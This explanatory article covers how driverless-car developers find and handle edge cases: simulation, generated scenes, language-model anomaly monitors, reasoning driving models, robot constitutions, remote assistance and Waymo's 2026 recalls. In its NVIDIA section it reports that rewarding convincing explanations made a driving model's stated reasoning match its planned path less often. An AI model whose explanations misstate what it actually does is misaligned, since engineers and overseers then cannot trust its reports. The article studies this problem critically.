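Sun and colleagues turned the approach into open-source software. Each hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For instance, a rear-end collision becomes possible when a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle travelling at least 5 metres per second more slowly. The software can also close lanes for roadworks, and the surrounding traffic then queues or takes other routes.

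In the 2026 tests, Autoware crashed about once every 330 simulated miles, compared with once every 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. The team also found that it could not get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly. Nobody had listed this failure in advance, and the developers fixed it after the team reported it.

The roundabouts are good evidence that the simulator finds unknown failures. The crash rate is weaker evidence that the method reduces the driving needed to find crashes, because Autoware would crash 100 times in about 33,000 ordinary simulated miles. The reduction would matter for a car as safe as a human driver, which would need 33 million miles to crash as many times. The team ran physical tests, including one in which a Tesla passed tests of two skills, only to show that such testing is feasible.

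### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Simulators have traditionally either used hand-designed roads and objects or replayed recorded drives. In a replay, other road users cannot react to the car being tested. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may drive into it, although a real driver would have slowed. Waymo therefore considers replay insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation, in which the traffic responds to the car.

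A world model is a learned model that generates what happens next in a scene. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a huge and varied set of videos. It produces both camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can control it by describing a scene in words, by placing road users and changing the road layout, or by choosing how the car drives. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

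Other developers are building similar tools. NVIDIA offers Cosmos, a family of video-generating models. Mobileye uses a tool called Genario to recreate failures that Meteor has found and vary the light, weather and position of obstacles.

The generator has learned from far more than one company's driving, which is its main attraction. Waymo can simulate an elephant even if its fleet has never encountered one. But a simulation that looks convincing may still produce the wrong sensor readings. Waymo transfers knowledge from 2D video into lidar, and there are presumably few real lidar readings of elephants to compare with the result. Sun and colleagues add that world models often show vehicles moving or interacting implausibly, and that the problem grows as a simulation gets longer, though they were criticising earlier models and promoting a different kind of simulator. Waymo says a more efficient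 version of its model can run longer scenes while staying realistic.

A realistic scene also doesn't specify how the car should respond. A generator might produce 1,000 scenes with crossing guards, some holding the paddle out and others holding it at their side. Someone still has to decide when the car should stop and check that the generator drew the paddle positions correctly.

Waymo says that simulating the "impossible" prepares its cars for rare situations and creates a more rigorous safety benchmark, but neither Waymo nor Mobileye reports how much its generated scenes improve driving in real rare cases. A convincing experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with generated examples of a rare situation and one without, and test both on real recordings of that situation that were not used in training. If the copy trained with generated examples failed on 10 of 50 recordings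 and the other failed on 20, the generated examples probably helped. If they failed on 17 and 20, the difference could easily be chance. The experiment would also need to check that the generated examples had not made the model worse at ordinary driving.

These experiments are easiest for situations that are rare but already recorded, such as a fallen motorcyclist. Developers may have no real data for testing how a system handles a tornado.

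### What if the simulator is wrong?

A simulated search can explore only what its simulator represents. If every stop sign in the simulator stands on a fixed pole, a billion simulated miles will never include a construction worker holding one. The usual reply is that unforeseen failures often come from new combinations of familiar things, which an interactive simulator produces without anyone scripting them. The roundabout failure supports this, but a new kind of object or gesture will appear only if somebody adds it or a generator has learned it.

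Importance sampling also relies on knowing the natural probability of each event. In the cut-in example, suppose drivers actually cut in during five runs in 1,000 instead of the assumed one. The true failure rate is then five in a million, but the 900 runs still give an estimate of one in a million with an apparent error of 10 per cent, and more runs would reduce the apparent error without correcting the estimate.

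Recordings may not show how often rare situations occur either. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that the available data often contain only typical behaviour. They estimate the atypical behaviour from a theory of how people make decisions with limited information and attention.

Liu and colleagues instead use research on what causes crashes. Each driver in their simulator has a small probability of briefly failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. The team adjusts the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes resembles the official statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

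The match is close partly because the team tuned the errors to crash statistics. It shows that the simulator can reproduce how often people crash, but not that each cause has the right frequency, because too many cut-ins and too few red-light violations could give the same total. It also doesn't show how people behave around driverless cars, which may differ from how they behave around each other.

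Testers can check how much an uncertain frequency affects the result. Because the weights include the natural probabilities, testers can multiply the weight of every cut-in by five, as if cut-ins were five times as common, and recalculate the result without another run. The uncertainty is harmless if the car would be acceptable at both frequencies, but if it would be acceptable at only one, testers know to measure how often cut-ins happen on real roads. Frequencies matter less for finding faults, because engineers can often confirm a failure on a test track and fix it without knowing exactly how rare it is.

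A developer could also measure how much its simulator leaves out. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 hazardous events on real roads, and engineers find that the simulator could have produced 950 of them. The simulator then cannot produce about 5 per cent of the hazards the fleet records, however many miles it runs. Like the missing-mass estimate, this figure covers only events that somebody noticed, and developers can calculate it only once cars are on the road.

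## Can general-purpose models supply the missing judgement?

Simulators and fleet recordings cover only the situations that somebody has modelled or encountered. For the rest, many developers look to general-purpose models, which learn from broad text, images and video before anyone adapts them to driving. Such a model may have learned enough about trucks and traffic lights to treat a traffic light on the back of a truck as cargo, without anyone writing a rule for it. In tests since 2023, these models have picked out many odd combinations that older detectors miss, but they also raise false alarms and make confident mistakes, and their explanations don't always match what the car does.

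Ed Olson of May Mobility made the case for general-purpose models to Tech Brew. He compared collecting edge cases to playing Pokémon and said it works badly because new situations keep arising. A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons has seen very little, but can reason through unfamiliar situations. Olson expects a car that could do the same to need far less data than one that learns by rote.

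### Why copying drivers is not enough

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce what human drivers did in recordings, but the recordings don't include the drivers' reasons. When a driver waits at a hand-held stop sign, for example, the picture might also contain a worker's jacket, cones and a queue of cars, any of which would predict the waiting equally well. Thousands of varied examples would rule out the wrong explanations, but a rare case may have only three. *Alpamayo-R1* (Cao, Che and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes imitation as a stand-in for the real aim of pursuing the goals behind the driver's actions.

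Copying also gives a model no practice in recovering from its own errors. During training, it predicts each step from what a competent driver had just done, but on the road it has to continue from its own previous actions. If it drifts sideways by 5 centimetres a second, after 20 seconds it is a metre from any path in its recordings and has few examples of how to get back.

Good test scores can hide both problems. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Waymo, cites research on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset. That research found that a program can score well without camera images by extending the car's recent motion, because most driving continues as before.

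### Asking a language model what looks wrong

Tesla cars have switched out of automated driving because of unlit traffic lights carried on a truck, and have braked for stop signs pictured on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies. Each object is familiar, and the car may identify it correctly, but the combination is misleading.

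Their monitor checked images from a simulated car's camera twice a second. An object detector turned each image into a list of phrases, such as "traffic light on a truck". A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was then told to consider step by step whether anything on the list could confuse the car, and it classified the scene as normal or anomalous. The researchers built 69 test drives, some with ordinary signs and lights, others with a billboard, a loaded truck or a stray object such as an elephant.

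The monitor caught 46 of 50 anomalies. It also raised a false alarm on 22 per cent of ordinary observations, which at two checks a second is about one every 2.3 seconds. A car that reacted to each one would be undrivable. In the drives past ordinary traffic lights, the false-alarm rate was 46 per cent. Most of the errors came from the object detector. When the researchers replaced its output with correct descriptions, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and the false-alarm rate fell to 8 per cent.

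The scoring was generous because an anomaly counted as caught if any check flagged it while it was in view. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22 per cent of checks would catch 92 per cent of anomalies that stayed in view for ten checks. But a conventional detector, which measures how unusual a picture looks, had almost the same false-alarm rate (21 per cent) and caught only 48 per cent. Frequent alarms alone therefore don't seem to explain the language model's results.

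It was much worse at noticing when the object detector had made a mistake. It flagged 9 per cent of those errors, while a method that measures a model's uncertainty caught 80 per cent with a similar rate of false alarms. A language model that receives only a written list cannot tell that an entry is wrong if the list still sounds plausible.

Another weakness is that a language model used as a monitor may flag what would confuse a person, which is not always what confuses a machine. In one experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls, and the researchers added objects that resembled the blocks or bowls, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86 per cent of these lookalikes and only 16 per cent of the unrelated objects, which is close to what people would do. But the arm failed about 30 per cent of the time with nothing added, often by reaching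 for empty parts of the table. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which tested several newer models on the same kind of question, argues that the monitor needs information about the particular vehicle, because a car tuned for crowded streets will fail differently from one tuned for country roads.

### A quick check before a slow answer

Language models can take too long to answer for a moving vehicle. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, divided the work in two. A small language model turns the description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that scenes with similar meanings get similar lists. Write e for the embedding of the current scene and eᵢ for those of scenes in which the robot has worked well. The anomaly score is

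s(e) = −max over i of (e · eᵢ)/(|e| |eᵢ|),

which is low when at least one stored scene is very similar. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 95 per cent of normal scenes fall below it. If that threshold is −0.90, a scene whose closest match has a similarity of 0.97 passes, and one whose closest match reaches only 0.80 sets off the alarm.

The alarm starts a larger language model, which decides whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which safe alternative to take. Meanwhile, the controller follows a path from which it can still reach every alternative. In 500 simulated drone flights, this design always reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. A planner that looked for an escape route only after detecting danger did so 15 per cent of the time. These results do not show that the language model chose the right area. In a separate text-only test with an imaginary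 air taxi, GPT-4 intervened in 89 per cent of dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of harmless ones.

For driving, the quick check alone did better than asking a large model directly. Using correct lists of the objects in simulated street scenes, it flagged 95 per cent of anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms, while GPT-4 flagged 74 per cent with 19 per cent. Some of the missing judgement therefore came from the vehicle's own record of normal driving, but that record can be too narrow. In a version that compared pictures instead of descriptions, false alarms rose from 5 to 57 per cent when the stored scenes came from other routes, which would be a serious problem for a fleet entering a new city. The text version did not have this problem.

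### Driving models that write before they steer

A general-purpose model can also drive the vehicle. Xu and colleagues describe Waymo's EMMA, which uses Google's Gemini to plan a path, locate objects and interpret the road, all expressed as language tasks. In August 2026 Waymo wrote that it had since moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. It also said models combining vision and language help its system reason better about scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. Waymo's models are proprietary, so this is the company's own assessment.

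NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 model takes in video from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It produces a short explanation, such as slowing because pedestrians are crossing, and then a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving and then on 700,000 clips with explanations. The people and software writing these explanations had to identify causes from the two seconds before each decision, so that they would not cite events the driver could not yet have seen.

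On difficult recorded scenes, the model's path averaged 0.87 metres from the human driver's, against 0.99 metres for a version trained without explanations. That measure uses the closest of six proposed paths, although a car can drive only one. Cao and colleagues also ran both versions in 75 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 11 per cent of scenes with the model and 17 per cent with the version trained without explanations. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, which they present as a 25 per cent reduction. With 75 scenes, the difference is about one scene, and they give a margin of two to three percentage points on each figure. The other road users followed recorded paths and could not react to the car.

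### Does the explanation control the path?

In one of NVIDIA's examples, the text described the car stopping and then accelerating, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. Cao and colleagues tried to prevent such mismatches with reinforcement learning. One reward came from a second model, which graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. Another came from a simple program that checked whether the manoeuvre in the text matched the one in the path. The table gives the results as they added each reward.

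| Training | Explanation score | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Also a reward for matching | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Also a reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good explanations made them more convincing but less reliable as a guide to what the car would do. Penalising unsafe paths directly reduced close encounters the most, but slightly lowered the explanation score. The final version still produced a mismatch between explanation and action, or text the program could not interpret, in 17 per cent of cases.

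A match also doesn't prove that the text caused the path, since the model could have derived both from the same picture. A better test would be to change the text from "stop for the worker" to "continue" and keep the picture the same. If the path did not change, the text was not influencing it.

NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (10 November 2026) introduces a successor, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which is small enough to run in a car and writes explanations only when needed. NVIDIA reports that training in an interactive simulator improved the model's driving in that simulator by 48.9 per cent compared with its best earlier version, not with a human driver or a competitor. The model is available to download, so outsiders could try changing the text it writes.

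Writing takes time, and a car at 50 km/h covers the following distances before each system responds. The response times come from different computers, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| System | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding check, with its object detector | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Alpamayo-R1's trajectory-only counterpart | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 with explanation | 0.10 s | 1.4 m |
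| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 0.16–0.19 s | 2.2–2.6 m |
| GPT-3.5 over a network, step by step | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4 over a network, step by step | 18.9 s | 262 m |

Alpamayo-R1's time was measured on a workstation processor. The figure for Alpamayo 2 Edge is for NVIDIA's in-car computer and comes from an AI-generated summary accompanying NVIDIA's article. If both figures are right, delay is no longer the main obstacle for a compact model, although a large model consulted over a network would still be too slow for an emergency.

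Writing explanations only when needed saves time, but the model still has to recognise which scenes are unusual. The most dangerous edge cases may be the ones it treats as routine.

### Rating the alternatives

Waymo's 2025 data set includes human ratings of alternative paths, because a situation can have more than one acceptable response. Xu and colleagues collected its 4,021 difficult driving segments, which include debris, roadworks and cyclists losing control. They searched Waymo's driving logs with software, then had people review the results. In one trial, only about 0.03 per cent of 6.4 million miles passed both steps.

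For each scene, trained raters pick the moment when the car has to make a decision and choose three possible paths for the next five seconds. Each path starts with ten points. It loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when several faults coincide, and at least one path must score at least six.

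A model's proposed path earns points for being close to a rated one. Write s for the rating and m for the larger of two ratios, the forward error and the sideways error, each divided by the error allowed. The score is

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0).

At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the allowed sideways error is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. Suppose a path is rated ten, and the model's path is 1.5 metres to the side of it after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five, with no forward error. The model's path scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2, at three seconds and ten at five seconds, for an average of 6.6. The calculation uses the rated path that gives the highest score, and the result cannot fall below four.

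These ratings measure judgement better than distance from a single recording does, and the two measures agree only loosely across the models that outside teams submitted. But an error of 1 metre still earns full marks, even though it can make the car hit a cyclist instead of passing safely. Because the minimum score is four, a harmless path that nobody rated can also score the same as a fatal one.

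The 2025 results modestly support reasoning in words. Poutine, the best model described, writes out its reasoning and scored 7.99. AutoVLA, which also does this, scored 7.56, and Swin-Trajectory, a small network without a language model, scored 7.54. Poutine and AutoVLA used different training data, and Poutine's training rewarded the rating score itself, which Xu and colleagues consider the main reason it gained more from reinforcement learning. Poutine's lead may therefore owe more to training on the score used to rank the models than to writing out its reasoning.

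### Constitutions for robots

Engineers could also give a general-purpose model written rules and leave it to apply them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a set of such rules a constitution. The rules are ordinary sentences placed in the model's instructions, such as one to deal with fire hazards. They used software to write the rules from examples of what can go wrong.

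One set of questions began with ordinary photographs of homes and offices from a robot's camera. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the photograph to include it. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules to prevent the bad ones. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg might be fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table. Another set of questions came from hospital injury reports, including one about a man slicing carrots without using the slicer's guard.

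The resulting ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can judge if an instruction is undesirable in its context. With the best constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3 per cent of the time, a higher rate than with no constitution or with human-written ones. Automatically revising the rules in one constitution raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

Disagreement on about one question in six is too much for a robot to rely on the model alone, but the figure does not measure how often the model would err in everyday use, because the benchmark concentrates on difficult cases. The full collection has 2.9 million instructions, and only 1,140 of them have human labels. Gemini generated many of the questions as well as the rules, so a hazard it missed could be absent from both. Sermanet and colleagues therefore added a smaller set of questions written by people. They also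 found that a short constitution leaves more to the model's judgement, while a long, specific one holds up better if someone has tampered with the model.

General-purpose models are attractive for driving because they can take rules in plain language that are hard to write as formulas, such as "obey a stop sign only when it is meant for you." But the model must still decide whom the sign is meant for, which is the difficult part.

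### A balloon in front of a traffic light

In his 2026 Hot Chips keynote, Waymo's Daniel Rosenband showed a picture in which software had mistaken what appears to be a red balloon in front of a traffic light for a red light. ASCII.jp reports that Gemini, which is made by Waymo's parent company, apparently still cannot tell whether the object is a balloon or a light. The article does not state the Gemini version or the number of attempts, so this is an illustration and not a measured failure rate.

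The traffic lights on a truck are real lights, and language models have the knowledge of the world needed to recognise them as cargo. With the balloon, the mistake comes earlier, in identifying the object. If the object detector lists it as a "red traffic light", the scene appears normal, and the list gives a monitor no sign of the error. Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor caught only 9 per cent of errors of this kind. Stopping for a balloon is usually a nuisance, but a model that had learned to dismiss red lights as balloons would be far more dangerous, so simply making the model more sceptical is not a solution.

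A model that asked for help when unsure would do less damage, but Koopman points out that machine learning tends to be over-confident in edge cases, and he considers this problem far from solved. Fluent explanations may make it worse, because they can persuade an engineer just as easily when they are wrong.

### Faults that are hard to train away

Waymo could change the priority between its two school-bus rules. An end-to-end model doesn't store such a priority separately, so engineers have to guess which examples would remove the fault, retrain the model, and check that they haven't damaged its good behaviour, which depends on the same parameters.

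Koopman tentatively blames end-to-end learning for the failed attempt to retrain Waymo's cars on school buses. That failure is weak evidence of this difficulty, because Waymo says its system is not purely end-to-end. The robot arm's unexplained failures are better evidence that faults in such models can be hard to trace. NVIDIA's experiment supports both sides, because rewarding better explanations worsened the match between text and path, but a further reward repaired it. Developers can correct a learned fault when they can measure it thousands of times in training, which is rarely possible for an edge case.

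NVIDIA replies that explanations give engineers something to inspect and allow checks while the car is driving. That is an advantage over a model that outputs only a path, provided that the text reflects how the model chose the path. The company's work also has less independent confirmation than readers might assume from the number of papers. Marco Pavone co-wrote both Stanford papers on language-model monitors, worked on Alpamayo-R1, and wrote the November article with a colleague. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1's driving on its own data and in its own simulator. It also ran the model on city streets without a human taking over, but did not report how far the car drove.

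Waymo accepts that a pure end-to-end model risks becoming a black box. It has added what it calls an independent validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and can block the path. Outsiders have not tested how often the layer catches a mistake, or whether it shares the driving model's perception and therefore its blind spots.

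## What happens when the system meets an unforeseen case?

A driverless car will sometimes meet a situation its developers didn't foresee. The car then has to detect the problem, reach a safe state and often ask a person for advice. The developer has to fix the fault before other cars repeat it. Waymo issued four recalls in 2026 for faults unrelated to school buses, and in three of them its first remedy was to keep its cars out of the conditions that had caused trouble. Even so, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

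### Detecting the unfamiliar

A runtime monitor is a program that checks during a drive whether the situation still suits the system. The simplest monitors compare measurements with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD allows up to 2.5 millimetres of rain an hour and the sensors indicate 4, the car has left its ODD. This works for conditions that a sensor can measure or a map can show, but not for conditions that nobody listed.

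Other monitors score how unfamiliar the input is. Some measure its distance from known examples, as Sinha and colleagues' quick check does. Others compare the outputs of several separately trained models. If five models estimate the probability that an object is a pedestrian as 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the object may well be unlike anything in their training data.

Both approaches tend to miss new combinations of familiar things. A monitor that scores objects one at a time will not flag a construction worker holding a stop sign, because people and stop signs are both familiar. A monitor that scores the whole picture compares it with thousands of other streets that contain people and signs, and the detail that matters, the hand holding the sign, is tiny. At 20 by 20 pixels, a hand fills 0.04 per cent of a million-pixel picture. Comparing five models may not help either, because if they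 all learned from pictures of fixed signs, they will probably all classify this one as fixed.

A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. A monitor that runs twice a second makes 28,800 checks in four hours. If the company can accept one unnecessary call for help per car in that time, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than one in 28,800. Sinha and colleagues' check, with its 5 per cent rate, would raise 1,440 false alarms. Developers can merge alarms about the same scene or ignore any that last only a moment, but they may then miss a real hazard that was visible only briefly.

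### When is stopping dangerous?

A car that can't continue its trip should enter a minimal risk condition, which is the least dangerous state available. It might stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or carry on to the next exit.

The best choice depends on the road. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable in a city but deadly on a freeway. A driver approaching at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², needs 109 metres to stop. If a driverless car has stopped just past a bend where drivers can see only 80 metres ahead, that driver will hit it. At 50 km/h, the driver would need only 35 metres.

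Moving to a better place to stop can also cause harm, as it did in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard but hit the pedestrian too. According to Mission Local's *Cruise robotaxis grounded by DMV* (2023), the taxi then tried to pull over because it had detected a collision, and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet at 7 mph.

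In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and then dragged her while pulling over. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. It also accused the company of initially failing to disclose the dragging, which Cruise denied.

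### What does a remote assistant need?

A car that has stopped because it can't resolve a situation often needs a person to get it moving again. Koopman argues that, outside very restricted conditions, robotaxis are not yet viable without remote assistants. He sets four requirements for remote assistance to be safe.

The car has to detect when it needs help, which depends on monitors with the weaknesses described above. The remote assistant then has to understand the situation, and a live picture may not be enough. Koopman's examples of what the assistant may need to find out include whether a pedestrian on the ground was struck or tripped, whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, and whether something is under its tyres. The last of these matters because, in the Cruise collision, the car dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it.

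The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 278 metres in 20 seconds, so an assistant is mainly useful to a car that has stopped or can safely wait. A company may also, for other safety reasons, forbid its assistants to move a car remotely.

Finally, the company has to keep assistants' mistakes rare because the car often can't detect them, as when an assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. Koopman calls for training, qualifying and monitoring assistants.

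He also says that every automated-vehicle incident in the news is a failure of one of these four conditions. This claim is hard to disprove, because any mistake by the software can count as a failure to ask for help. It also draws attention away from better fixes. Waymo's cars, for example, needed to rank two rules about school buses correctly, and asking a person at every bus would have been a poor substitute.

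### How many assistants are enough?

If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 4,000 sends one help request every four hours, the fleet sends 1,000 requests an hour. At one minute per request, it needs about 17 assistants. If something makes every car send four requests an hour, the fleet sends 16,000 requests an hour and needs about 267 assistants.

Requests arrive unevenly, so the company might keep 30 people on duty for an ordinary day, enough to answer 1,800 requests an hour. In the surge, even if waiting cars send no new requests, about 1,700 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them would wait almost an hour. But if the company kept 267 people on duty all the time, about 250 would usually have nothing to do.

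The calculation for an ordinary day assumes that cars run into trouble at unrelated times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals across the city and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but requests for confirmation spiked, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

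The cars had the right rule for dark signals, so the problem was mainly a shortage of capacity. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. At a later hearing reported by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), officials said that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the original one at the power company. Waymo acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

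Some of the stopped cars blocked each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Waymo could reduce the surge by letting cars cross dark signals without asking, but it would then lose a check on the cars' judgement. Koopman wants companies to arrange extra staff for events like this and to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the episode showed the need to regulate companies' use of remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). More staff would not be enough if a disaster cut the connection to the cars, so the cars also need a way to clear the road on their own.

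### Four recalls in 2026

The recalls show what happened when cars met conditions they handled badly and did not stop.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Slowed for flood water, then drove on | Avoid places and times with a high flood risk |
| Freeway construction | 3,871 | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Restrict freeway driving |
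| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Stop freeway driving |
| Police hand signals | 4,488 | In one crash, moved off after losing sight of an officer | Update the software |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the incident on 20 April that preceded the flood recall. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed, a response better suited to shallow water than to a flood.

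Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. It had had at least one earlier warning, on 4 April, when another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water, according to Traffic Technology Today. The restrictions also seem to have been too narrow, because in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas when cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said in a filing in early May that it was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the remedy.

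NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the 13 events in the construction recall. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the system ranked two reasonable aims wrongly.

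These 13 events happened on only three days. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may read it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. One unusual layout can therefore cause seven incidents before anyone intervenes.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and again on 19 May. It began to install new software on 16 June and to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The update made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave the zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one.

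### California closes its freeways to Waymo

The repair did not end the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing Waymo's filing, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. As with the school buses, outsiders would need to know how many closures the cars encountered to tell whether the software had made the incidents rarer.

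*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the two incidents that the California DMV cited. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. For a driving model, this is another new combination of familiar elements: police cars, flashing lights and lane changes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls having no idea what was happening when he first met a traffic break in California. He guessed that the officer probably didn't want anyone to pass, and that was enough for him to slow down and stay behind.

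On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The agency noted that the new incidents had followed the corrective action taken after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

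Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November, along with another about police hand signals. The car-news site AutoSpies gives the fullest public account of the second. On 8 May, one of the officers directing traffic by hand at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

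The car should have stayed still because an officer had signaled it to wait, but the signal was no longer visible. A person would remember the order and assume it stands until somebody cancels it. For the car to do the same, its software has to store the order, connect it to that officer and determine what would end it. A specification to "obey an officer's signals" leaves out these requirements.

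### Why narrow the ODD first?

Restricting where cars drive can work before anyone understands the fault, which is a big advantage over retraining or new software. Waymo applied its first flood restrictions on the day of the incident, whereas the software repair for construction zones reached the last car six weeks after the May events. A restriction is also easier to check, because an inspector can confirm that no car is on a freeway but not that every car will recognise every arrangement of cones.

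The method works only if the developer can tell in advance where the condition will occur. Weather forecasts show roughly where flooding is likely, and road agencies publish many planned closures. When a closure isn't on any list, the developer has to exclude a much larger area, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on whole freeways to avoid a few closed lanes.

Police officers can direct traffic at almost any junction, so Waymo had no comparable way to keep its cars from encountering hand signals, short of withdrawing them. Instead, it updated the software from mid-September to 6 November. The last cars received the update 26 weeks after the crash, and the company kept operating in the meantime.

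It also kept operating when the Austin school district asked it to stay off the roads at school-bus times, a restriction that would have been easy to define because the buses run at known hours. Whether a company narrows its ODD therefore depends on cost and on its confidence in its software, as well as on what is technically possible. Narrowing the ODD also moves some of the risk elsewhere, because a trip that avoids the freeway uses city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

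### From an incident to a repair

A restriction gives engineers time to find the cause. Waymo's monitoring of cars in service had detected the first school-bus event that the company later traced to the rule conflict. Such monitoring can also find a problem before a regulator steps in. A 2025 recall covered 1,212 Waymo vehicles whose software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers, which led to at least seven low-speed crashes. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* reports that Waymo had identified the problem and begun work on updates before NHTSA's investigation. All the cars had the repair by late December 2024, but the recall still followed months later because US law requires one even for a safety defect that the manufacturer has already fixed.

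Monitoring is more useful if the developer decides beforehand which results would indicate a problem. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement linked to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds.

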